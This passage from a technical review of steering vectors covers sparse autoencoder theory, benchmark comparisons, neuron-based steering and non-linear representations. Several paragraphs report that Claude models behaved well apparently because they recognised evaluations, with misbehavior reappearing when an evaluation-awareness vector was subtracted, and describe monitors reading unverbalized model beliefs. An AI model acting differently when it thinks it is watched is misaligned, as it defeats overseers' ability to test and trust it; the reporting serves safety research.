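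4. **Diverse combinations.** For each concept in V, the pairs in which it stays the same must, taken together, include changes in all the others. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously, so that exact coincidences between them have a probability of zero.

The first half of the last assumption, called support variability, can hold even when no training pair changes one concept alone. Suppose there are three concepts, and each pair changes two of them: the first and second, the first and third, or the second and third. Whenever one concept stays the same, the other two change, so the assumption holds. Now suppose the first two concepts always change together, while the third sometimes changes alone. The second concept then never changes in pairs where the first stays the same, so the assumption fails, and no amount of such data can separate the first two concepts.

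The concepts can still be correlated. If French and formality change together in 95 percent of pairs, the remaining 5 percent can satisfy the condition, provided they include pairs in which each changes without the other. A researcher who suspects two concepts are entangled can also use the condition to decide which pairs to collect.

### From mixed columns to separate ones

Joshi and colleagues prove their result in two stages. The first, Proposition 1, uses the first three assumptions but not the limit on active latents. Under these assumptions, the learned decoder equals A_V L for some invertible matrix L. The true columns, paired with a suitable encoder, can rebuild every difference exactly, so any optimal solution must do so too. Because the changes span the whole space, a decoder that rebuilds every difference must span the same space as the true columns, but its own columns can be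 any mixtures of them that span that space.

Perfect reconstruction therefore isn't enough for steering. Column k of A_V L is

L₁ₖa₁ + L₂ₖa₂ + L₃ₖa₃ + …

and adding it changes every concept whose entry in the sum isn't zero. With two concepts, for example, the learned columns might be a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂. A change of three units in the first concept and one in the second is 3a₁ + a₂, which these columns rebuild exactly as 2(a₁ + a₂) + 1(a₁ − a₂). The reconstruction error is zero, yet the first column raises both concepts, and the second raises one while lowering the other. To undo the mixing, a researcher would need labeled pairs that each change a single concept, which is the supervision that SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

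Proposition 2 adds the fourth assumption and sets β to the true average number of concepts that change per pair. The learned decoder must then equal A_V except for the order and scale of its columns, so each column is a multiple of one true concept direction.

Mixed columns fail here because they require too many active latents. With the columns a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂, changing the first concept alone by three units requires 1.5 of each column, so two latents are active where one concept changed. Mixing helps only when both concepts change by exactly the same amount or by exactly opposite amounts, which has probability zero under the continuity condition. Joshi and colleagues use a general version of this argument, taken from earlier work by Lachapelle and colleagues, to show that every mixture raises the average above β.

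The continuity condition also partly explains the problem with the merged column m. In that example, both concepts always had strength c, so m alone could rebuild their sum. If their strengths vary separately, m can supply the amount they have in common, but a second latent has to supply the rest. The merged column then still reduces the L1 norm, but no longer reduces the number of active latents.

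The guarantee doesn't establish which concept each column represents. To label the columns, Joshi and colleagues suggest adding each one in turn and reading what the model writes, which should work if each column changes just one concept.

### How closely the latents match known concepts

Joshi and colleagues tested the theory on final-layer activations from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M, with pairs of texts whose differences were known. They used the mean correlation coefficient to measure how well latents matched concepts. This measure pairs each known concept with one latent to make the total correlation as high as possible, then averages the correlations. A score of 1 means a perfect match up to order and scale.

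The table compares the SSAE on Gemma-2-2B with GemmaScope, a set of SAEs that Google trained on a large body of text, and with a linear probe that received the concept labels.

| Data | SSAE | GemmaScope | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–French word pairs | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Correlated French and German word pairs | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
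| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The largest gap is on the correlated data, where the theory predicts that ordinary SAEs will perform poorly. The data are occupation names, some paired with a French translation and some with a German one. GemmaScope's SAEs weren't trained on these word lists, but the three kinds of SAE that Joshi and colleagues trained from scratch scored even lower, between 0.50 and 0.55.

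The guarantee made almost no difference on refusal. The SSAE and GemmaScope both scored far below the probe, so the activations contained information about refusal that neither method captured in a single latent. On the biographies, the SSAE's score varied by about 0.21 between runs, which is more than its lead over GemmaScope.

The advantage was also less consistent in Pythia-70M. On the correlated word pairs, the SSAE scored 0.71 and an existing SAE for that model scored 0.70, though SAEs trained from scratch scored 0.55 or less. On sycophancy, the SSAE scored 0.43, below the existing SAE's 0.49. Together, the results support the claim that an SSAE can separate correlated concepts in simple word pairs, but they are much weaker evidence of a benefit for behaviors such as refusal, which are the ones people most want to steer.

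A latent can match a concept well and still have a poor column, so Joshi and colleagues also tested the columns. They took held-out pairs that differed in one concept and computed the cosine between the column and the actual difference in activations. SSAE columns generally did better, most clearly when several concepts changed at once or were correlated. They also learned an English-to-French vector from words for occupations and applied it to words for household objects. The SSAE's vector transferred, while those from ordinary SAEs did no better than simple baselines. Both tests compare activations with activations, so neither measures what the model would write.

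### Where the guarantee stops

The second assumption rules out superposition among the changing concepts, though superposition is what led researchers to SAEs. An SSAE's guarantee allows any number of concepts to exist, but the number that change across the training pairs can't exceed the number of dimensions. Joshi and colleagues say that pairs are easy to obtain, since any two random texts from a dataset will do. But two random sentences from Wikipedia can differ in topic, tone, tense and much else, and over millions of such pairs the number of changing concepts could easily pass the limit. The guarantee is most believable for narrow datasets, where someone has already restricted what can change.

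The proof also assumes one latent per changing concept. In the experiments with language models, Joshi and colleagues didn't assume they knew this number, so they used as many latents as the activations had dimensions. With that many latents, a column could mix concepts. When they tested the effect of extra latents, the match fell from 0.99 to 0.75 on correlated word pairs and from 0.93 to 0.69 on truthfulness. However, the columns' cosine with the actual differences rose, and Joshi and colleagues couldn't tell whether mixing caused the lower scores.

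A further gap lies between the quantity in the theorem and the one in the training code. Proposition 2 limits the number of active latents, but in practice the SSAE limits the L1 norm, for the same reason that ordinary SAEs do. The two can favor different columns. Suppose two concepts at right angles change together, by almost equal amounts, in 80 percent of pairs, and each changes alone in another 10 percent. This data can satisfy all four assumptions. Compare the true columns a₁ and a₂ with a dictionary that contains a₁ and the merged column m:

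| Columns | Average active latents | Average L1 norm per unit of change |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ and a₂ | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| a₁ and m | 1.9 | 1.47 |

The true columns use fewer active latents, as the theorem guarantees. But the mixed dictionary has a lower L1 norm, because m accounts for nearly all of the joint change with a norm of 1.41 instead of 2. So the version of the SSAE trained in practice can still learn a mixed column from data that meets every assumption.

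Most of the experiments use the final layer, where the theory behind linear representations is strongest. Joshi and colleagues also tried other layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The columns matched the actual differences best at the last layer and almost as well around layers 13 to 15, which is encouraging for people who steer at middle layers. At any layer, the guarantee depends on z = Ac, so if a concept isn't represented as a direction, no choice of training pairs can recover one for it.

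The evidence about what a steered model writes comes from one experiment on gender. Joshi and colleagues chose the SSAE column that best tracked gender in the biographies, added it at the last layer of Gemma-2-2B, and had the model continue sentences about chief executives, physicists and other professionals. Female pronouns became dominant at a strength of 1, while GemmaScope's column needed a higher strength. The published continuations also show side effects. At a strength of 1, the model continued "The physicist worked late in the laboratory to" with "her research paper, her mind racing", which has a pronoun where a verb should be. At a strength of 5, two continuations of English prompts began in Japanese, with the word for "she" or "her". The score counted only gendered words, so switching languages did not lower it.

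## The view that other directions steer better

Some researchers accept that adding a vector can steer a model, but would compute the vector from labeled examples or take it from the model's own weights instead of using an SAE decoder column. Someone who wants a model to write more French already knows which concept to change, and can easily collect texts with and without it. SAE training doesn't use that knowledge, so the SAE may have no column that fits the concept.

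### Testing 500 concepts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared several ways of steering on 500 concepts in the instruction-following versions of Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They took the concepts from the labels of GemmaScope latents, so each concept had a decoder column that was supposed to represent it. The supervised methods learned from 144 examples per concept, written by a language model, half of which contained the concept.

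The steered models then answered ordinary instructions that had nothing to do with the concept. Another language model judged each answer, giving 0, 1 or 2 for how well it expressed the concept (c), how well it followed the instruction (i) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0. An answer with 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A helpful, fluent answer that never mentions the concept scores 0, as does a rant about the concept that ignores the question. In the gender test by Joshi and colleagues, a model could switch to Japanese without losing points, but here that would probably lower its score.

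Every steering vector has too little effect at low strengths and garbles the text at high ones. Wu and colleagues therefore used half of the instructions to choose a strength for each concept, then scored the answers to the other half.

### Vectors from labeled examples

The simplest supervised vector in the comparison is the difference-in-means, the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it:

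v = μ₊ − μ₋

If activations follow z = Ac, the difference-in-means vector v equals A(c̄₊ − c̄₋), where the bars mark averages, so it contains every concept whose average differs between the two sets. If the French examples are also a little more formal, v might be a_French + 0.3a_formality, and adding it would make the output more formal too. A difference-in-means vector can therefore be a mixture of concepts, just like an SAE column. But the person who collects the texts can balance them for formality, whereas an ordinary SAE provides no way to specify which two concepts to keep apart.

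A linear probe can learn from the same examples, but it yields what Haufe and colleagues call a filter, while the difference-in-means is a pattern. In their brain-recording example, channel 1 is s + h and channel 2 is h, where s is the signal and h is the heartbeat. Suppose s is 1 in half of the recordings and 0 in the rest, and h has the same average in both halves. The difference-in-means is then (1, 0), which adds only signal. The probe learns the weights (1, −1), and adding those would raise the signal by 2 and lower the heartbeat by 1.

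Wu and colleagues also introduced a method of their own, ReFT-r1. It is a form of representation fine-tuning, which trains small changes to a model's activations and leaves its weights alone. ReFT-r1 learns one vector w per concept and uses it both to detect the concept and to steer. Training repeats four steps:

1. On a text that contains the concept, take the dot product of w with the activation at each token, and replace negative results with zero.
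2. Average the k largest values, and add that multiple of w to every activation.
3. Run the remaining layers and measure how well the model predicts the text.
4. Adjust w to improve the prediction, with an L1 penalty on the values outside the k largest.

Because of step 3, w depends partly on how the later layers process it. The SAE's loss, the probe and the difference-in-means depend only on activations at one layer.

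For the SAE, Wu and colleagues used the decoder column of the latent whose label had supplied the concept. They also tested two methods that don't add a vector. For LoRA, they trained small additions to the model's weights on the same examples. For prompting, they had a language model write an instruction asking for the concept, then put that instruction before the user's request.

### What the scores mean

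The averages below cover both models, with two layers tested in each.

| Method | Average steering score (out of 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 |
| SAE column, chosen by label | 0.165 |
| SAE column, chosen with labeled examples | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 |

If every successful answer had scored 1.5 and every other answer 0, prompting would have worked about 60 percent of the time, ReFT-r1 36 percent, difference-in-means 16 percent and SAE columns 11 percent.

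Difference-in-means beat the SAE, but both did badly, and the gap depended on the layer. At the earlier layer in each model, difference-in-means averaged about 0.31 and the SAE 0.18. At the later layer, they were almost level at about 0.17 and 0.15. The benchmark is therefore much better evidence for ReFT-r1 than for simple contrast vectors.

Its lead suggests that training a vector on its effects helps, but this can't be the whole explanation. Wu and colleagues also trained a plain steering vector to make the model predict texts with the concept, and it scored close to zero.

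Prompting has an advantage over the vectors because Google had trained both models to follow instructions. That is no reason to prefer a vector, though, if the goal is only to make a model mention apple trees.

### Better detection, no better steering

Wu and colleagues also used AUROC to measure how well each vector detects its concept. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept gets a higher value than one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The latents with matching labels scored only 0.695, which is poor given that their labels are supposed to describe what activates them.

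One possible remedy is to ignore the latents' labels and choose latents by how well they detect the concept. Wu and colleagues searched each SAE for the latent that best separated the labeled examples, which raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917. The decoder columns of these latents steered no better than those chosen by label, and slightly worse on average. Linear probes detected concepts better still (0.940) but had the lowest steering score in the table. Difference-in-means detected concepts about as well as the probes (0.942) but steered more than twice as well, as we would expect because it gives a pattern and a probe gives a filter.

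That explanation doesn't apply to SAEs, because their decoder columns are already patterns. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) attributes their weaker steering to choosing latents by the tokens that activate them.

Wu and colleagues caution that the labels were generated automatically and may be poor. If a latent labeled "baseball" really stands for tables of numbers, steering with its column should produce tables of numbers, and the judge would count this as a failure even though the error is in the label. This matters a great deal for the theory that columns are concept directions, but less for someone who looks up "baseball" in a public catalog and has to work with the latent listed there.

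### Discovering concepts and acting on them

Supervised vectors exist only for concepts that someone has thought of. In 2025, Kenny Peng and colleagues therefore proposed using SAEs to discover unknown concepts and supervised methods to act on known ones. The persona latents in GPT-4o fit this proposal well. Wang and colleagues used the SAE to find out what fine-tuning had changed. Once they knew, someone could in principle have built a contrast vector from quotations by villains.

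Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar position after spending much of 2024 on SAEs. Its members include Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Arthur Conmy, who had worked on gated and JumpReLU SAEs. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes what went wrong. The team had hoped SAEs would give an interpretable representation of any activation, and it measured progress by reconstruction error at a given sparsity. The error fell, but nobody knew how low it had to be, or what an SAE with a somewhat lower error could do that the previous one could not.

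Tasks with an outside standard of success were more informative. The Google DeepMind team had predicted that a classifier built from a few SAE latents would hold up better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar kinds of text, but this was mostly wrong. Attempts to use SAEs for unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model, also gave poor results. SAEs did reveal unexpected things, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it knows facts about. The team concluded that SAEs are a powerful tool for discovery, but that someone with a clear target does better to build a dataset for it. It gave SAE research a lower priority because it judged that the results didn't justify how much the field was putting into it.

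Its main example of a clear target comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behavior had fallen to 0 percent, apparently because the model had become better at noticing tests and behaved well when it did. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being evaluated, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Prompting is of little use here because telling a model that it isn't being tested would hardly make it less suspicious. Google DeepMind reports that the best vector came from a single contrasting pair of prompts, and that SAEs did not beat it.

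This result covers one behavior in one model, and SAE columns did better than contrast vectors in the test by Templeton and colleagues. However, they had picked columns they already knew worked. In the evaluation awareness test, researchers chose the target first and then compared methods for reaching it, which is closer to the situation of someone with a behavior to fix.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, an AI system, has since used the same approach. It was asked to improve the math performance of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model made by Alibaba, and found that the model kept getting stuck in loops. Astra wrote short pairs of texts, with and without repetition, derived a direction from them and built it into the model's MLP weights. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, show that this edit amounts to activation steering. It pushes activations along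 one fixed direction, by an amount that depends linearly on the current activation. The direction from Astra's invented texts worked substantially better than one from Qwen's real outputs, probably because the texts in a short invented pair differ in little besides repetition, while real outputs that loop also differ from those that don't in topic, length and difficulty.

### Using an SAE to clean up a supervised vector

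The two kinds of method can also work together. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, start from labeled texts and use an SAE to reduce whatever else differs between them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Encode the activations of texts with and without the concept.
2. Score every latent by the difference between its averages on the two sets, divided by the sum of its variances, and keep the k latents with the highest scores.
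3. Multiply the values of those k latents by a factor m, between 10 and 100, and leave the others as they are. Decode the result and add the reconstruction error back.
4. Compute the difference-in-means, or train a probe, on the altered activations.

For the difference-in-means, the effect is easy to work out because the decoder only adds up columns. Multiplying latent j's value by m adds (m − 1)zⱼdⱼ to the activation, so the new vector is

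v′ = v + (m − 1) Σ (z̄ⱼ₊ − z̄ⱼ₋) dⱼ

where the sum runs over the k chosen latents. Suppose that texts showing sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, also happen to be longer, and that v is 1 unit of a sycophancy column plus 0.5 units of a length column. If the method selects only the sycophancy column and m is 10, v′ is 10 units of sycophancy plus the same 0.5 units of length. The noise is still there, but it has gone from half the size of the signal to a twentieth. When m is large, v′ is close to a weighted sum of decoder columns, with the labeled examples supplying the weights.

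Zhao and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with 50 prompts per concept. The success rate is the share of answers showing the desired behavior with steering, minus the share without it.

| Concept | Difference-in-means | With SAE | Linear probe | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 18% | 24% | 10% | 22% |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 28% | 30% | 6% | 20% |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 12% | 18% | 14% | 18% |
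| Amazon reviews | 38% | 44% | 18% | 22% |
| Political speech | 20% | 36% | 12% | 22% |
| Twitter sentiment | −2% | 2% | −2% | 8% |

The SAE helped in all twelve comparisons, and the answers stayed about as relevant to the topic. But the gain of 2 percentage points on corrigibility for difference-in-means is only one answer out of 50, so it could easily be chance. Some of the improvement may also come from tuning, because Zhao and colleagues tried 35 combinations of k and m for this model, while the ordinary vectors have neither setting.

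They checked their explanation by amplifying latents outside the chosen set. This generally lowered the success rate, as expected if those latents carry noise, but sometimes made little difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest an SAE may spread a concept over several latents, some of which the selection misses. If so, the hybrid avoids one weakness of steering with a single column, because it can use thousands of columns at once.

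### Neurons' output vectors

In late 2026, a rival appeared that requires neither labeled examples nor a dictionary. Each neuron in an MLP has an output vector, which is a column of the last matrix in that MLP. The MLP's update to the residual stream is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation:

update = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + …

This sum has the same form as an SAE's reconstruction, with neurons in place of latents and output vectors in place of decoder columns. But the model itself computes the sum, so there is no reconstruction error and nothing to train. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, which gives nearly 460,000 output vectors.

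Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a project of Anthropic's fellows program, describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. They used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons, based on the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions, and the output of the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates an internal vector into words that the model is likely to say. The neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons generally beat keyword search but usually lost to classifiers trained on labeled examples.

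It is easy to pick the wrong neuron or the wrong sign. One neuron in Llama contributes "John" for both the password-cracking tool and the Gospel writer, but its automated description, which is based on when it activates, doesn't mention John. Its activation is also negative in these cases, so it adds −w to the stream, and steering with w would push the model away from "John". Even without the labels, then, a person or an AI agent still has to work out what each neuron contributes.

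The J-lens can also produce steering vectors when run in reverse, from words to a vector. Makwana (2026), in *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, tried this on Qwen3-1.7B with a handful of words per concept. The vectors worked well for simple behaviors, such as answering in capital letters. For complex behaviors that a short list of words can't capture, the vectors were brittle, and the steered model was prone to hallucinate.

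Goodfire, an interpretability company, has studied neurons on a larger scale, and researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit lab, have also worked with them directly. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero on each forward pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had a single role, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare second role involving tornadoes.

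AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron. With these descriptions, a judge model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This is an easy test, because most random text is unrelated to any given description. In a harder test, agents used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. Both results concern what activates a neuron, and AxBench's results on detection and steering give reason to doubt that a neuron with an accurate description must also have a good steering vector.

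### Did researchers misread superposition?

If neurons are this readable, the field's decision to give up on them needs explaining. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay from Goodfire, Cammarata blames a misreading of the early evidence for superposition, some of which he had helped produce.

In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, in which a signal for cars fed into neurons for dogs. They concluded that the network stored the car signal among the dog neurons to save space, and that later neurons could recover it by reading the right combination. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit like it.

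InceptionV1 also had a last layer in which almost no neuron made sense. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in its architecture, made worse by weak tools for studying it. With standard architectural improvements but the same training data and model size, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had many neurons for particular kinds of car. The theory of superposition suggests that the smaller networks should have packed more unrelated concepts into each neuron instead.

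He thinks most of the remaining mixtures arise because neurons come to respond to more things step by step. One neuron in a language model responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Its triggers look unrelated to anyone who examines it only at the end of training.

Cammarata gives preliminary figures for a modern language model, Qwen3-32B. About 90 percent of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations count separately) have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he had started found only 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. He warns that the new figures depend on how one distinguishes a single job from two, and on how many weak activations one counts.

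If Cammarata is right, much of the original reason for training SAEs disappears. Researchers adopted them to separate concepts that the network had supposedly packed together arbitrarily. If the network doesn't pack concepts this way, an SAE only approximates, with some error, something that researchers could study directly. Most of the latents that Templeton and colleagues sampled had no close match among neurons in earlier layers. The SAE may have found concepts that no neuron represents, but on Cammarata's account, many of these latents might instead be groups of related neurons that tend to be active together.

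But steering would still cause interference even if every neuron had a single, readable meaning. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the 14,336 output vectors of a single layer's neurons can't all be at right angles to one another. Adding one of them must therefore change the residual stream's component along some of the others.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum post by testingthewaters (2026), praises Goodfire's work but argues that its value depends on the texts behind it. Interpretability is largely meant to help anticipate what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, where a description that fits ordinary text may fail. Testingthewaters proposes tests on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, on gibberish, on system prompts and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.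 Testingthewaters also suggests that an explanation should, at a minimum, predict the model's behavior better than reading the prompt does. This would be a good test for SAE labels too.

### What the laboratories work on now

Interest in neurons has spread quickly. Neuronpedia, the public catalog of SAE latents, added 8.6 million neurons from nine models on November 9, 2026, according to its *The Residual Stream*. Goodfire has deprecated its desktop interface for steering Llama-3-8B with SAE latents, according to a February 2026 notice on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

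Anthropic, which did more than any other company to popularize SAE steering, has also changed its research priorities. According to Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team used to aim to fully understand neural networks by decomposing them into interpretable parts. During 2026, it shifted toward research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially monitoring models for misalignment that they don't express in words and finding the causes of unwanted behavior. It did so partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

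Neither goal requires a complete dictionary of concepts, and one of Anthropic's newer tools doesn't use a dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced an autoencoder whose code is ordinary text. One language model describes an activation in words, another tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and reinforcement learning trains the two together. Like an SAE, it learns from reconstruction and needs no labels, but it doesn't have to express an activation as a sum of fixed columns. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, though Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider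 them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

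## The view that linearity should not be relied on

Decoder columns, difference-in-means vectors and neurons' output vectors have different origins, but people steer with all of them on the assumptions that adding more of a vector gives more of a concept and that adding two vectors gives two concepts at once. In November 2026, Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, described two experiments in which neither assumption held. He accepts that adding vectors can steer a model well, but he objects to treating directions as concepts when designing safety measures or forming intuitions about what a model will do.

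### One vector for four tasks

Hewitt used gradient descent to find vectors that, when added, make example answers of the desired kind more likely. A penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, limits how far steering changes the model's predictions. In one task, negative sentiment, a prompt might ask for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop, and a language model classifies the answer as negative or not.

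In the first experiment, a single vector v steers the model toward four different tasks at four different strengths, with only one task at each strength. This contradicts intensity as scaling, the tenet that a longer vector means more of the same concept. In the second experiment, v₁ steers toward one task and v₂ toward another, but v₁ + v₂ steers toward a third, unrelated task. This contradicts composition as addition, the tenet that the sum should steer toward both tasks.

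Hewitt takes the results as evidence that models process directions in highly non-linear ways. But some of this behavior could arise in a model that represents every concept linearly. Suppose a model is choosing between an ordinary word and four others, each of which belongs to one task, and every word's score changes in a straight line as α grows:

| Word | Score | α = 0 | α = 1.5 | α = 2.5 | α = 3.5 | α = 4.5 |
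|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Task 1 | α − 1 | −1 | **0.5** | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Task 2 | 2α − 3 | −3 | 0 | **2** | 4 | 6 |
| Task 3 | 3α − 6 | −6 | −1.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** | 7.5 |
| Task 4 | 4α − 10 | −10 | −4 | 0 | 4 | **8** |

A different word is the most likely output at each steering strength, even though v is only a mixture of four concept directions in unequal amounts. Real tasks don't always compete for the same words, since an answer can be both negative and formal. The selectivity Hewitt reports therefore probably also depends on non-linear steps in later layers.

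The second result has a similar explanation. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the directions for the three tasks, and let

v₁ = a₁ − a₂ + 0.6a₃, v₂ = a₂ − a₁ + 0.6a₃

Their sum is 1.2a₃. If 0.6 units of the third concept are too few to affect the answer but 1.2 are enough, each vector alone steers toward its own task, and the sum steers toward the third.

So the two experiments are further evidence that a vector's steering toward a concept is not enough to show that it is the concept's direction, but neither experiment refutes the equation z = Ac.

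### Are optimized vectors a fair test?

Hewitt anticipates the obvious objection that gradient descent can search thousands of coordinates for a peculiar vector that no ordinary text would produce. He sees no reason to call decoder columns or difference-in-means vectors more natural, since an average of activations in a high-dimensional space is a strange object too. He adds that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better and degrade the text less. He says anyone who relies on the distinction should define naturalness formally and show that the definition withstands his counterexamples, and he allows that such a definition may exist.

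How well a trained vector steers depends on its training objective, since ReFT-r1 did well in AxBench and a plainer trained vector did not. Good steering also doesn't show that a vector is the one the model itself uses. In 2024, jacob g w, a researcher who posts on the forum LessWrong, found that several different vectors in one language model could trigger very similar behaviors.

The bigger limitation is that Hewitt trained his vectors to behave this way. His results show that such vectors exist, but not how common they are among vectors that researchers obtain for other purposes. A decoder column is trained to help reconstruct activations from ordinary text, at the magnitudes that occur there, and nothing in that training rewards a different effect at each strength. Testing whether columns behave like Hewitt's vectors would require adding many of them at several strengths and checking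 whether each one produces the same concept at every strength.

There is also evidence that steering vectors rarely match decoder columns. Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* used SAEs to decompose steering vectors for 950 concepts, made with four methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B. The latent for the intended concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4 percent of the time, not significantly better than chance. Inaccurate latent labels could account for part of this. Still, the result is a reason for both Hewitt and Hewitt's critics not to apply conclusions about one kind of vector to the other.

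### Memory stored by size

Some networks learn to use one direction for several purposes without being trained to. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 symbols. GRUs read one token at a time and store all their memory in a single vector.

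The smallest networks stored a token's position as a size. With made-up multipliers, the memory of the sequence a, b, c would be

v_a + 0.1v_b + 0.01v_c

The largest term dominates, so the network outputs a. It then receives a as its next input and removes v_a from the memory, which leaves b's term as the largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to read the next. In this code, the length of v_a gives the position of a, with 1 meaning first and 0.1 meaning second. Adding more of v_a doesn't give more of any one thing, and Hewitt's first experiment showed the same for an optimized vector.

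To test this explanation, Csordás and colleagues tried to change single tokens in the memory. With the linear methods, they looked for a separate subspace for each token, or for each pair of neighboring tokens, and swapped its contents. With the onion method, they added a difference such as v_d − v_b, scaled to suit the position. The table shows the share of sequences that the network then repeated with the intended change.

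| Size of memory vector | Linear, single tokens | Linear, pairs | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The larger networks did store each position in its own subspace, as the linear representation hypothesis predicts. Csordás and colleagues think the smaller networks didn't because they had too few dimensions. A separate direction for every symbol in every position would take about 300 directions, while an onion representation needs only 30. They point out that language models also have far more concepts than dimensions. But they didn't test transformers, and a code that has to be read in order is of little use to a model that may need any concept at any time. The result proves that ordinary training can produce a non-linear code, but it is weak evidence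 that language models contain one.

### Days of the week in a circle

Circular representations have turned up in language models themselves. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for concepts that need more than one dimension and don't split into simpler parts. Latitude and longitude, for instance, would not count, because they are two separate quantities that happen to describe the same place. The search used SAEs in three steps:

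1. Group decoder columns that have high cosines with one another.
2. Rebuild activations using only the columns in one group.
3. Look for shapes in the rebuilt activations, by eye or with statistical tests.

In GPT-2, one group of sparse autoencoder features represented the seven days of the week in order around a circle, and other groups did the same for the months and the years of the 20th century. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

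A circle might be a by-product that the model never uses, so Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 such questions right, and 125 of 144 about months. At the word "Monday", they moved the activation's position on the circle to that of another day, such as Thursday, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. If the model uses the circle, its answer should shift from Wednesday to Saturday. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. With everything else averaged out, the circle was the only part of the activation that still specified a day. (GPT-2 has the circle too, but got only 8 of the 49 questions right, so having a circle doesn't mean that a model can calculate with it.)

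When the days of the week lie on a circle, adding the same vector to each day cannot always give the next day. If Monday is at (1, 0) and each following day is 51.4 degrees farther counterclockwise, the step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), while the step from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87), which points almost the opposite way. Adding the Monday–Tuesday step to Thursday gives (−1.28, 1.22). That point is well outside the circle, and its angle has moved back toward Wednesday instead of forward to Friday.

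A column can still steer toward a particular day. Adding three times Wednesday's position to Monday's gives a point closest in angle to Wednesday but about three times as far from the center as any actual day. The extra distance may matter little, because Mistral's answers depended mainly on the angle when Engels and colleagues tried positions inside and outside the circle.

Moving every day forward by one requires a rotation. If R is the matrix that rotates the plane by 51.4 degrees, then

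Rx = x + (R − I)x

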